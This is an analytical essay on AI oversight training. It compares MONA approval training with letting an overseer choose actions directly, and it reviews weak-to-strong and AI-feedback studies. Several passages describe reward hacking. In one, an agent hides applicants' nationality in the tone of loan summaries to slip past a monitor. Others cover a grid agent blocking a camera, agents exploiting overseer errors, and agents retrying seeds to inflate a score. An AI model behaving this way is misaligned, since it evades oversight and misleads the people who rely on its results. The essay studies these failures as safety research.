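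Over five runs with each method, the ordinary RL agent scored far above 0.4, although the overseer's deductions stayed below 0.002. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and changed nothing else, the agent's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The summaries seem to have conveyed nationality through their tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. Her summary was approving and cited a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but was negative and cited very little disposable income when it described her as English.

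The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference to its results.

For this task, the paper does give a rough estimate of how well direct choice performs. The researchers had a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash make the decisions from the agent's summaries. With MONA, the agent's lead over the frozen model was about 50% of the agent's own reward. If the agent earned 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2, which corresponds to 60% correct decisions.

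| Basis of the decision | Correct decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0 |
| Frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash reading the MONA agent's summaries (estimated) | about 60% | about 0.2 |
| Cash flow alone (close to the MONA agent) | 70% | 0.4 |
| Nationality (close to the ordinary RL agent) | 100% | 1.0 |

An overseer doing the whole task would write its own summaries, but these would probably contain much the same facts. The summaries the agent wrote before training already covered income, expenses, occupation and education.

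The best legitimate rule only requires comparing two numbers, yet a capable language model gets only 60%, probably because the rule is a strange way to lend money. It accepts anyone with a dollar left after expenses. In an example from the start of training, a woman who had $1,728 a year left after expenses asked to borrow $5,000. The untrained agent rejected her, as a cautious lender might, but the cash-flow rule would accept her. In this dataset, an overseer that accepted only applicants with at least 7% of their income left over would disagree with the cash-flow rule about a quarter of the time and would earn about 0.2. If such caution explains the 60%, adding a sentence to the overseer's prompt to explain the rule would bring it level with the MONA agent.

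The agent instead learned the rule from the labels, which the overseer never saw. The overseer judged only whether the summary gave away the applicant's nationality, not whether the decision was good. Since almost no summary did, almost all of them got the same score, and the agent could learn very little from the overseer's scores.

A mistake in one experiment supports this reading. The researchers flipped the sign of the overseer's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary RL agent still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through their tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. If reversing the overseer's judgement changes so little, that judgement is unlikely to explain the MONA agent's improvement.

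The agent also received no reward for putting useful facts in its summaries. The team had expected to need one and was surprised that the task worked without it. Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that seemed relevant. With long applications and a strict word limit, the agent would have had more to learn from approval.

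A fairer test of direct choice would give the overseer some of the information in the labels, for example by putting fifty past applications and their outcomes in its prompt. But every Welsh applicant in those records would be marked "accept" and every English applicant "reject", so the overseer could easily notice the pattern and use it, which the task forbids. Developers would have to remove nationality from the records first. An overseer that hasn't seen such records has no particular reason to think that Welsh applicants are better borrowers, and swapping nationalities would reveal any prejudice it already had.

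### Does performance at step 0 stand for the overseer?

In the online discussion, the author who leaned towards the inventive agent relied on the existing training curves. At step 0, the agent is still the frozen model. If the overseer is the same model, the curve starts at the overseer's performance, and any later rise in ground-truth performance comes from training. Under MONA, ground-truth performance rises in both language-model tasks.

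This is a sensible way to get a baseline without extra measurement, but it works only if the agent at step 0 behaves as the overseer would. In the programming task it doesn't, because at step 0 the agent is following instructions to write bad code. The author acknowledged this and said the overseer was "stronger" than the agent. A better baseline would be the same model with an ordinary prompt. Measuring it on the 500 problems set aside for evaluation would take about a thousand calls to the model, one for the tests and one for the program in each problem.

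The author also offered to bet that MONA would make a powerful model that had not yet had much training in coding better at it than its overseer, because checking whether a single test is valid and correct is easy enough for a weaker model. That seems plausible, but much of the improvement would probably come from running the programs. Running a program and seeing that it passes seven of ten tests provides information without requiring the overseer's judgment. An overseer choosing actions directly could also run its program, look at the three failures and try again. If the author won the bet against an overseer that had to write programs without running them, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of training on approval.

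The argument works better for the lending task, where the agent and the overseer are the same model and nobody told the agent to do badly. The one remaining difference is that the agent is prompted to give only a decision, while an overseer acting alone could think first. Even so, the trained agent probably beats direct choice by about 0.2 points, but that advantage comes from the labels.

The author acknowledged that the experiments mix in feedback that doesn't come from an AI, and called this a realistic model of future AI development. It probably is, since developers who have test results or repayment records will use them. But because of that feedback, the rise cannot show that training on approval beats asking the overseer. The researchers could test this by replacing the label with the overseer's opinion of each decision. The agent would then learn the overseer's lending standards,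 and if those standards are what limits the frozen model to 0.2, the agent would also end up at about 0.2.

An agent can also improve on the frozen model without producing ideas beyond it. Gemini 1.5 Flash could easily have suggested calling a sorting function or comparing income with expenses. In these tasks, training made the agent do reliably what the model could already do. That is valuable, but a better prompt might achieve it too.

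### Camera Dropbox

The grid game has no language model. An agent on a four-by-four board is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can hack the game by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and the game stops after 50 moves. An intended solution of 8 moves would earn 0.92 points, and a hack of 20 moves would earn 1.80.

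To produce approval, the researchers first computed an ideal policy using a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for a second box. The approval for a move is the total reward that this policy would still collect after that move. Blocking the camera gets no extra approval because the ideal policy wouldn't go on to push in a second box, and the wasted moves lower the approval slightly. Lindner told Filan that the totals use the flawed reward, but this should make no difference, since the two rewards differ only when a second box goes in.

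Heath analysed the data that the researchers released on agents with neural networks. In that analysis, the agent trained with ordinary RL ended up hacking in 91.5% of games and playing as intended in 7.7%, while the agent trained with MONA and exact approval hacked in 0.0% and played as intended in 99.9%.

If the overseer chose actions directly, it would solve every game in the intended way, because the overseer here is the ideal policy, which does so by construction. Lindner conceded in the interview that one could just imitate it. A MONA agent can at best match this overseer, and 99.9% comes very close. The result shows that training on approval can give an agent nearly all of its overseer's skill without giving it an incentive to hack.

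The researchers then added random noise to the approval. This hurts the trained agent but not the ideal policy, which doesn't use the noisy scores to choose moves. Even modest noise matters because good and bad moves have such similar scores. A move in the wrong direction wastes two moves, itself and the one needed to go back, so its approval without noise is only 0.02 lower than that of the right move. If each score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong move gets the higher score 44% of the time. At 0.9, one of the noise levels in the paper, this rises to 49%.

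The paper's simplest version of MONA is equivalent to an overseer that scores every move and takes the one with the highest score. It uses value iteration, which calculates the best move by working backwards from later rewards. With a horizon of one step there are no later rewards to consider, so it takes the move with the highest immediate reward plus approval, without any trial and error. The published results for this version therefore also apply to an overseer that acts on its own noisy scores. An overseer could do better only by choosing better moves than the ones it scores highest.

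A longer horizon made up for some of the noise in the approval. Lindner recalled that horizons of about five to fifteen steps still gave good behaviour, and that the noise did much less damage than he had expected. Horizons longer than that brought the hack back. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, requiring two or three boxes, longer horizons remained safe. But developers usually wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they couldn't rely on it to choose a horizon.

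Lindner also described random noise as fairly benign, because it has no tendency to favour hacks. An overseer that consistently approved of a box in front of the camera would be more dangerous. Still, agents with no approval at all avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval, though they needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

One experiment on the grid favours training over direct choice. The researchers took an agent that always hacked and trained it using MONA with exact approval. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. Direct choice includes no training that could remove a bad habit. For example, an overseer might block the camera when it chooses actions, perhaps because its earlier training rewarded similar tricks, but give such moves low scores when it judges them. If it chose the actions,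 it would keep blocking the camera, whereas an agent trained on its scores would stop, even if the agent began with the same habit. The overseer would also stop if it checked its own scores before each move.

In this way, direct choice could lead to more reward hacking than approval training, contrary to the guess that started the discussion. This could happen only if the overseer's judgement is better than its behaviour, and none of the published MONA experiments measured whether that is true of Gemini 1.5 Flash or any other overseer.

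### Learned approval in Heath's extension

Exact approval is practical only in small grids. The learned approval that Heath tested came from two simple classifiers, which took a move, the position and the time as inputs. One estimated the probability that the move belonged to intended play, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

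The best run had a horizon of one step, and it showed no hacking and 11.9% intended play. The agent may have failed to hack because it failed at nearly everything, since hacking is harder than the task itself. The result is therefore not good evidence that the learned overseer kept the agent safe while lowering its performance.

A hacking score of zero can be weak evidence that an agent won't try to hack. Suppose an agent tries to hack in every game but gets any given box into the hole only 11.9% of the time. If its attempts at the two boxes are independent, it gets both in about 1.4% of the time. Over 100 test games, it would have about a 24% chance of never getting both in, even if the camera were already blocked. The agent also has to block the camera itself, which makes a score of zero even more likely.

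The agent's average score of −0.363 per game on the corrected reward supports the same conclusion. An agent that wandered for all 50 moves without pushing in a box would score −0.50, so most of its games probably went roughly like that.

The absence of reward hacking is even weaker evidence because the training runs were so short. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 games if each runs to the 50-move limit, while the original agents trained long enough for at least 20,000 games. In a few dozen games, an agent may never have blocked the camera and then pushed in two boxes, so it would have had little chance to learn to do so under any reward.

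The contrast between 91.5% hacking under ordinary RL and zero under learned approval is misleading because the 91.5% comes from the original long runs. An ordinary RL agent stopped after 1,536 steps would be a better comparison, and it might hardly hack either. The 11.9% is also the best result from a range of settings, most of which had only one run, so luck may have raised it.

Heath acknowledges most of this. He warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour, good or bad, and that longer training could produce either competence or hacking. He also discloses that language-model tools wrote parts of the code and ran some of the experiments, although the settings and outputs are public for others to check.

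A more informative figure would be the share of hacks among games in which the agent gets at least one box into the hole. This share is about 92% for ordinary RL and zero for MONA with exact approval, where the agent gets a box into the hole in nearly every game. It is also zero for the best learned overseer, but only about twelve of 100 test games would count towards it. Even if one in five such games were really hacks, a sample of twelve would contain none about 7% of the time.

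## Evidence from language models on whether the student surpasses the judge

Lindner told Filan that an agent could imitate a person, which would be safe but limited. He hoped that training on a person's approval would do better than imitation, as his experience with students' research proposals suggests.

Researchers have tested similar ideas on language models that write or choose a single answer. They call the agent a student and the overseer a judge when it scores answers, or a teacher when it supplies answers to copy. The results depend heavily on whether the judge is stronger or weaker than the student.

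### Copying a stronger model

A strong model can help a student by writing answers for it to copy or by judging answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods, with GPT-4 and an early version of Claude as the strong models and much weaker open models, such as Llama and Mistral, as the students. The comparison used about 46,000 instructions from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

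In the usual method, the student first learns to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. GPT-4 then compares pairs of answers, and training makes the student more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. In the alternative method, the student learns to imitate GPT-4's answers, without any training on comparisons. GPT-4 scored the students by comparing their answers with those of a version of GPT-3 on 805 new instructions.

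For most students, copying GPT-3.5's answers and then training on GPT-4's preferences raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over copying GPT-3.5 alone. But copying GPT-4's answers did at least as well for every student, and the same was true when Claude was both teacher and judge. When the student first copied GPT-4's answers on a tenth of the instructions and then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the rest, the preference training added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from making up for GPT-3.5's poor answers.

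The same model, with the same prompt, judged the answers in training and in the final test, so the win rate measures approval rather than ground-truth performance. This should have favoured training on preferences, but that method still did not win.

As a substitute for direct choice, copying probably understates how well direct choice would do, because a small model imitating GPT-4 usually performs worse than GPT-4 itself. If the imitator matches a student trained on GPT-4's preferences, GPT-4 would very likely beat both. The experiment therefore supports direct choice when the judge is much stronger than the student.

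However, the students had little chance to discover anything, because the researchers collected the pairs before preference training began and one answer in each pair came from the teacher. In approval training, by contrast, the agent keeps trying new actions and the overseer keeps scoring them.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying brings the student close to the teacher's level. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improves them, but it leaves the student well behind because its attempts include almost no excellent answers to reinforce. In their model, the probability of an answer $a$ after training is

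$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_s(a)\exp\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is its probability before training, $r(a)$ is its estimated reward, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the student.

How much the student improves depends heavily on the spread of its attempts. Suppose the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the 100 answers, $\beta$ is 0.1 as in their example, and the student's attempts follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10 ranks, training raises the average attempt from the 40th percentile to the 50th. If it is 20 ranks, the average rises to about the 80th, ignoring the ends of the scale, and the student matches its teacher.

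Limited exploration doesn't explain everything. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral on pairs that included its own answers, its win rate was 71.1%, and when they used Llama's answers instead, it was 68.5%. Llama reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Llama's weakness as a student seems to have mattered more than whose answers it learned from.

The case for approval training is stronger when the judge is a person. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard argument that people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so their judgements can teach a higher standard than their examples. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people asked to write thousands of answers may not put much effort into each, though they prefer detailed answers when they see them. Boredom doesn't affect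 a language model's answers, and comparing two long answers may even take it more computation than writing one.

Later work has repeated the finding but limited its scope. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites it as a reason to credit the better data rather than the reinforcement learning. The survey also describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, so that training efficiently passes on the judge's flaws.

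In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), copying a teacher improved a small student model's mathematics much less than reinforcement learning did. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, learned from the teacher's worked solutions to 128 problems. Copying the full solutions raised its average score by 3.0 percentage points, while two forms of reinforcement learning raised it by 9.0 and 10.5 points. Both forms showed the student part of each solution, then gradually less, until it had to solve the problems without help by the end of training.

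The reward came from checking the final answer, not from the teacher's opinion of the student's work, so this may not be a counterexample to Sharma and colleagues even though the teacher was presumably the stronger model. The check revealed which of the student's own attempts succeeded, which the teacher's solutions did not. The result favours training when a reliable check is available, much as running the programs probably helped the MONA agent, but it doesn't show that a teacher's approval would have had the same effect.

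### On-policy distillation

A student that only copies finished answers can struggle after making a mistake its teacher would never make, because it has seen no examples of how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher scores every token, which is a word or part of a word. A common score for the token $x_t$, given the text before it, is

$$\log p_T(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_S(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

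where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token. The score is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token. Averaged over the student's own texts, the total score is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the student writes each token with the same probability as the teacher.

On-policy distillation resembles approval training because the teacher scores the student's own actions one at a time, without seeing what follows. But the score measures how likely the teacher would be to take an action, not how good it thinks the action is. In the restaurant example, the overseer might join the waiting list 97% of the time, ask for two tables for two 2% of the time, and use the reseller 1% of the time. On-policy distillation would train the agent towards those percentages, which give an expected value of about 0.60.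 Approval training would push the agent towards asking for two tables, worth 0.80, or using the reseller, worth 0.30, because the overseer rates both above its own usual choice.

On-policy distillation therefore aims to reproduce direct choice at a lower running cost. It makes most sense when the teacher is stronger than the student, and perfect training would only bring the student up to the teacher's level. Distillation doesn't reward the agent for finding actions that the overseer overrates, but it also gives up the possible gain from better actions that the overseer would approve of. If the overseer itself hacks, the agent will learn to hack too. A developer who is satisfied with the overseer's behaviour and only wants it to be cheaper should probably choose distillation over approval training.

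### Students stronger than their supervisors

An overseer may also be weaker than the agent, as a person supervising a superhuman system would be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on these labels, including the wrong ones. To see what the larger model was capable of, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

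$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

$P_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's score when it does the task itself, which is the direct-choice baseline that the MONA experiments lack. Any positive PGR means that the trained student did better than the supervisor. However, the student learned from the supervisor's answers, not through reinforcement learning on scores for its own attempts.

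The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of two-choice language questions, which covered subjects such as ethics and common sense. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing when it was much weaker. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is the closest to an overseer's work, so the low figure is discouraging for training a strong overseer on a weak one's judgements.

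The language results are surprising given the earlier argument that training adds nothing if the overseer can score every action. There were only two possible answers, and the supervisor had scored both. The students could still outperform the supervisor because they already had information it lacked, and because training did not make them copy it perfectly.

For example, suppose the supervisor labels 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. The student agrees with 65 of the correct labels and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. It gets 80 questions right, because it also rejects the other 15 wrong labels. If it had copied every label, it would have got only 70 right. Burns and colleagues found that their students copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer.

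The improvement therefore depends on stopping before the student learns the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student that copied the supervisor exactly would recover none of the gap. When Burns and colleagues trained students to predict people's preferences from the labels of much weaker supervisors, accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the students had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels.

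This is a poor fit for approval training, which rewards the agent for finding whatever the overseer scores most highly, errors included.

Burns and colleagues got better results when they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovered gap on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method works by letting the student overrule its supervisor. This helps when the student has better knowledge and the same aims, but much less when the overseer is there to stop the student from hacking.

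Later theory gives a clearer idea of which errors a student will leave behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student beats its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The idea is easiest to see with squared errors. Let $f$ be the correct answers, $w$ the teacher's answers and $g$ the student's. Suppose the student can produce $f$ and any mixture of the sets of answers it can produce, and training finds the set closest to $w$. Then

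$$\|g-f\|^2\le\|w-f\|^2-\|w-g\|^2$$

Geometrically, the lines from the student's answers to the teacher's answers and to the correct answers meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The student's squared error is therefore at most the teacher's squared error minus the disagreement between them. If the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's is at most 0.06. If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A large language model could easily reproduce a simple mistake, such as always trusting one website, so the theorem offers little protection against it.

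*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and other researchers working with Anthropic, followed up on the experiment by Burns and colleagues. The researchers used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%.

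One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, shows where such gains can come from. It first records which answer the strong model leans towards without any training. It then estimates how reliable each of the weak model's labels is, combines the two sources using Bayes' rule, and trains the strong model on the result. Suppose a weak label in favour of answer A is 70% reliable, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is

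$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}\approx0.37$$

so the method now favours answer B. Much of the improvement comes from what the strong model already knew. A developer with access to such a model should therefore also test it with a good prompt and no training. Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five correctly answered examples was often competitive with training for the largest models.

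The 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the recovered gap each time, and some tried one random seed after another to find a lucky one. The score therefore served as an observed reward for the agents. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew.

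### When judging is easier than producing

These experiments vary how strong the judge is compared with the student. The same model can also be better at one role than the other. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes measuring the gaps between how well a model generates answers, tells good ones from bad ones, and explains their faults. A model with a large gap between the first two abilities would reject many of its own answers, so training on its judgements could help even without a stronger teacher.

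In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used a judge and a student of equal strength to study why reinforcement learning works better than a simpler alternative. Both started as the same language model, which already wrote short summaries of online posts. The simpler method trained the student directly on human preferences between pairs of summaries. The reinforcement learning method used the same preferences to train the judge. The student then wrote 25 summaries of each post and was trained to prefer the one the judge ranked highest to the one it ranked lowest.

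Swamy and colleagues compare training a writer directly on preferences with training a judge on those preferences and then using the judge to train the writer. Everything the judge learns is already in the preferences, and they prove that under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same writer, provided that the judge and the writer can represent the same set of preferences. In practice, when GPT-4o chose between summaries, the writer trained with the judge won about 10–12 percentage points more comparisons. It also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods were meant to optimise, so its advantage was not only due to GPT-4o's choices.

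Their explanation is that a judge can learn a simpler rule than a writer needs. In their maze analogy, judging a completed route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn in every square. With limited data, a model may learn to check routes well but to find them badly. Reinforcement learning can then search for a writer whose output passes the check.

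One experiment varied the size of the judge to test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A judge much smaller than the writer was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as a judge of the writer's size, and a much larger judge was no better. A fairly small model therefore seems to be enough to judge a summary, even if writing one takes a larger model.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in difficulty. For two-word summaries, training with the judge improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word summaries, so a large number of possible actions is not enough to make training with a judge worthwhile.

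In another test, the reward was the number of words in the model's summary that also appeared, in the same order, in a summary written by a person. A judge can score this accurately only if it has access to the person's summary, and a writer with the same access could copy it. Training with the judge again gave no improvement.

For summaries of normal length, the experiment favours training on the judge. It doesn't quite compare training with direct choice, because the judge outputs a number and cannot write, so the nearest substitute is the writer trained directly on the same preferences. The judge could have used the same skill without further training if it had picked from that writer's summaries. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar advantage for AI feedback when the judge was the same size as the student, but that comparison was also with a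 conventionally trained model, not with the judge's own answers.

An overseer giving approval usually has a harder job than one judging a finished summary, because it has to judge a single step by what is likely to follow, which is what $Q$ measures. Swamy and colleagues argue that learning $Q$ is essentially as hard as learning to act, since a model that knows the value of every possible next step can choose the best one. Someone judging each turn in a maze, for example, needs to know most of the way out.

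This weakens Lindner's argument for agents that take many small steps. A research proposal is long and contains many of the reasons it is good or bad, so judging it could be much easier than writing it. But judging a click on "Menu" rather than "Reservations" takes about the same knowledge as choosing it. Approval training therefore looks more promising when each step is a complete document or program than when it is a click, though larger steps also give the agent more room to hack within each one.

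A language model may also have to do much of the work of producing an answer before it can judge others. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), the judge, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, writes its own answer, criticises other answers by comparing them with its own, and then states a preference. Students trained on these preferences improved substantially on standard tests. But an overseer that works this way has already produced an action by the time it gives its approval, so letting it choose the action directly would take no extra work at that step. It may also mark down good actions because they differ from its own, which would push the agent towards copying the overseer.

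### Stronger, equal and weaker judges

The experiments differ in more than the relative strength of the judge, but they fit a fairly consistent pattern.

| Judge or teacher compared with student | Study | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Sharma and colleagues | Training on preferences or copying the judge's answers | Copying, or a tie |
| Presumably stronger | *Unlocking the Unsolvable* | Reinforcement learning with checked answers or copying solutions | Reinforcement learning |
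| Equal | Swamy and colleagues | Training with a judge or directly on the same preferences | Training with a judge for normal summaries; almost a tie for two-word summaries |
| Weaker | Burns and colleagues | Trained student or the supervisor's own answers | Trained student |
| Weaker | Wen and colleagues | Trained student or the supervisor's own answers | Trained student |

When the judge is stronger than the student, letting the judge choose actions directly should usually perform better, unless the student also learns from a reliable check. The main reason to train a student in that case is to save money. When the judge and student are equally capable, training can help if judging is easier than producing, but otherwise there is little to gain. The MONA experiments with language models are examples of this equal case, apart from the handicap in the programming task.

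A student trained by a weaker judge can do much better than the judge would alone, but mainly because of what the student already knows. Approval training might not preserve this advantage. Burns and colleagues showed that a student surpasses its supervisor when it fails to learn some of the supervisor's errors, whereas an agent trained for approval gains whenever it finds a judge's error in its favour.

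All of these experiments also involve a single answer. Swamy and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning will have a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, including agent tasks, because acting well becomes harder while checking the result may stay easy. That is plausible when the reward comes from the finished task. But a MONA agent depends on a forecast at every step, and errors in those forecasts can add up, so the larger advantage may not carry over to training on approval.

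## How an agent trained on approval comes to exploit its overseer

At the fully booked restaurant, the overseer rates booking through the reseller 0.90 and asking for two tables for two 0.80, although asking for two tables is much more likely to get the party seated. This mistake does little harm while the agent rarely uses the reseller. Suppose that before training, the agent asks for two tables almost every time and tries the reseller once in 10,000 bookings.

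Training can make the rare action common. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so it has about a 10% chance of trying the reseller at least once in 1,000 practice bookings and is almost certain to do so in 100,000. When it does, it receives 0.90, which is more than it usually gets, so the training algorithm makes the action slightly more likely. The agent then tries the reseller more often, which gives the algorithm more chances to reinforce the action.

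In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each round of training shifts the odds between two actions by an amount that depends on the difference in their scores. If $B$ is asking for two tables and $C$ is using the reseller, then after $t$ rounds

$$\frac{\pi_t(C)}{\pi_t(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(C)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{\eta t(0.90-0.80)}$$

where $\pi_t$ gives the agent's probabilities after $t$ rounds and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. With $\eta=1$, the two actions are equally common after 92 rounds. After 184 rounds, the agent uses the reseller in all but about one booking in 10,000. If the overseer had given the reseller 0.81, this would have taken ten times as long, but the agent would have ended up in the same place. Real training is less regular, because the algorithm learns about an action only when the agent tries it, and a rare action may never take off.

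An overseer that chose actions directly, with the same habits and the same mistaken opinion, would keep using the reseller once in 10,000 bookings, because a high score doesn't change what it does next time. It searches for high-scoring actions only if developers have it score many candidates.

To learn this exploit, the agent only has to try the action and receive the score. It needs no information that the reseller is unreliable, or even that the overseer exists.

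Developers often slow this process by stopping training early or by penalising the agent for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from the initial behaviour is not directly related to how dangerous an action is. In the example, stopping after 46 rounds would leave the reseller at about 1% of bookings. But it would do the same to an action that started out equally rare and deserved its 0.90, so early stopping also gives up some of the discoveries that might justify training.

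Agents don't always learn a hack that would increase their reward. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could have earned more by letting whichever agent valued the item more win it for almost nothing. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried several ways to coordinate, such as hinting at how hard they would bid, and their rewards rose sharply when they both bid low. But they eventually went back to competing, which the researchers think was probably because two agents were learning at once over long episodes. Agents may fail to exploit an overseer's errors for similar reasons, at least until training methods improve.

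### What myopic optimisation removes

MONA is meant to stop the agent from learning to set up rewards that arrive later. The MONA paper makes this aim precise in Theorem 3.1, using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could earn more reward by setting that quantity directly. MONA does not stop training from reinforcing the reseller, because that mistake concerns a single action.

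To find these incentives, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. The agent has a control incentive on a quantity $X$ exactly when some path of arrows leads from its action, through $X$, to a reward that counts for that action. Let $s_i$ be the situation once the agent has taken action $a_i$. Under ordinary RL, all later rewards count for $a_i$, and each of them lies at the end of a path

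$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later situation and every later reward. Under MONA, only two rewards count for $a_i$, and the paths are short:

$$a_i\to s_i\to r^I_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i\to s_i\to r^A_i$$

The agent has a control incentive on the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, and on nothing later. In the booking task, the click that switches on the demonstration mode still causes "confirmed" to appear several steps later, but the resulting reward doesn't count for that click.

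This seems to match what happened in the programming task. Farquhar and colleagues report that the MONA agent also tried multi-step hacks during training. It did not learn them, because the training gave it no incentive to.

The proof relies only on the diagram's arrows, so the theorem is only as reliable as the diagram. If the overseer waits to see the next page before scoring a click, the diagram needs an extra arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r^A_i$, and the agent gains a control incentive on the next page. If the overseer waits until the end of the task, the agent has an incentive to influence everything between the click and the score.

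### What it leaves

The remaining incentive on $r^A_i$ is to influence the overseer's opinion, which the agent can do by acting well or by making a bad action look good. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that the incentive to manipulate applies only when the system shows its action to a person, not when it carries the action out. But training will still favour actions that distort the person's judgement as soon as the person sees them, and he reports that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

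Chatbots provide some evidence of how serious this problem is. David Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, since developers typically optimise one response at a time. Sycophancy, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to flawed human ratings, is therefore an example of what one-step training on approval can do. It also complicates the case for direct choice, because a language model acting as overseer has probably been trained this way too and may have learned habits that exploited its own raters. Direct choice leaves those habits in place without strengthening them.

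The MONA researchers argue for tolerating single-step hacks because they are easier to find and fix. When the programming agent special-cased its own tests, for instance, the trick was visible in one program, and a penalty on length removed its advantage. Farquhar and colleagues call this argument pragmatic, and it requires developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Longer steps may let the agent find better strategies, but they also give it more room to mislead the overseer. With a strongly superhuman agent, developers might need very short steps and have no reliable way of knowing how short.

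Multi-step hacks can also return by accident. In Appendix C.3, Farquhar and colleagues explain that an agent may take the first step of a hack because that step earns a high score for some other reason, and then need to learn only the remaining steps. Filan suggested how this could happen in the lending task. A model summarising a Welsh applicant's details might associate them slightly more with dragons, because of the Welsh flag or coat of arms, and so choose slightly different words. Nobody would have rewarded that word choice, but MONA rewards the agent in the next step for predicting the label, so the agent could learn to recognise the words.

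The MONA agent did not do this in the experiment. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding, and said that harder optimisation might still produce the behaviour. He thought an agent was much less likely to stumble on a hack that has to pass on more than one bit of information. Farquhar and colleagues also think that agents are highly unlikely to stumble on long hacks. That seems right for elaborate schemes, but the loan example needs only a faint statistical trace that the agent can learn to amplify. An overseer that did both steps itself might leave the same trace, but without training it would not learn to use it.

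Finally, the theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the agent does. An agent could pursue long-term plans because of its earlier training, or because it has acquired something like a character. MONA gives an agent no reason to start pursuing such plans, but one that already does may continue.

### Six ways of constructing approval

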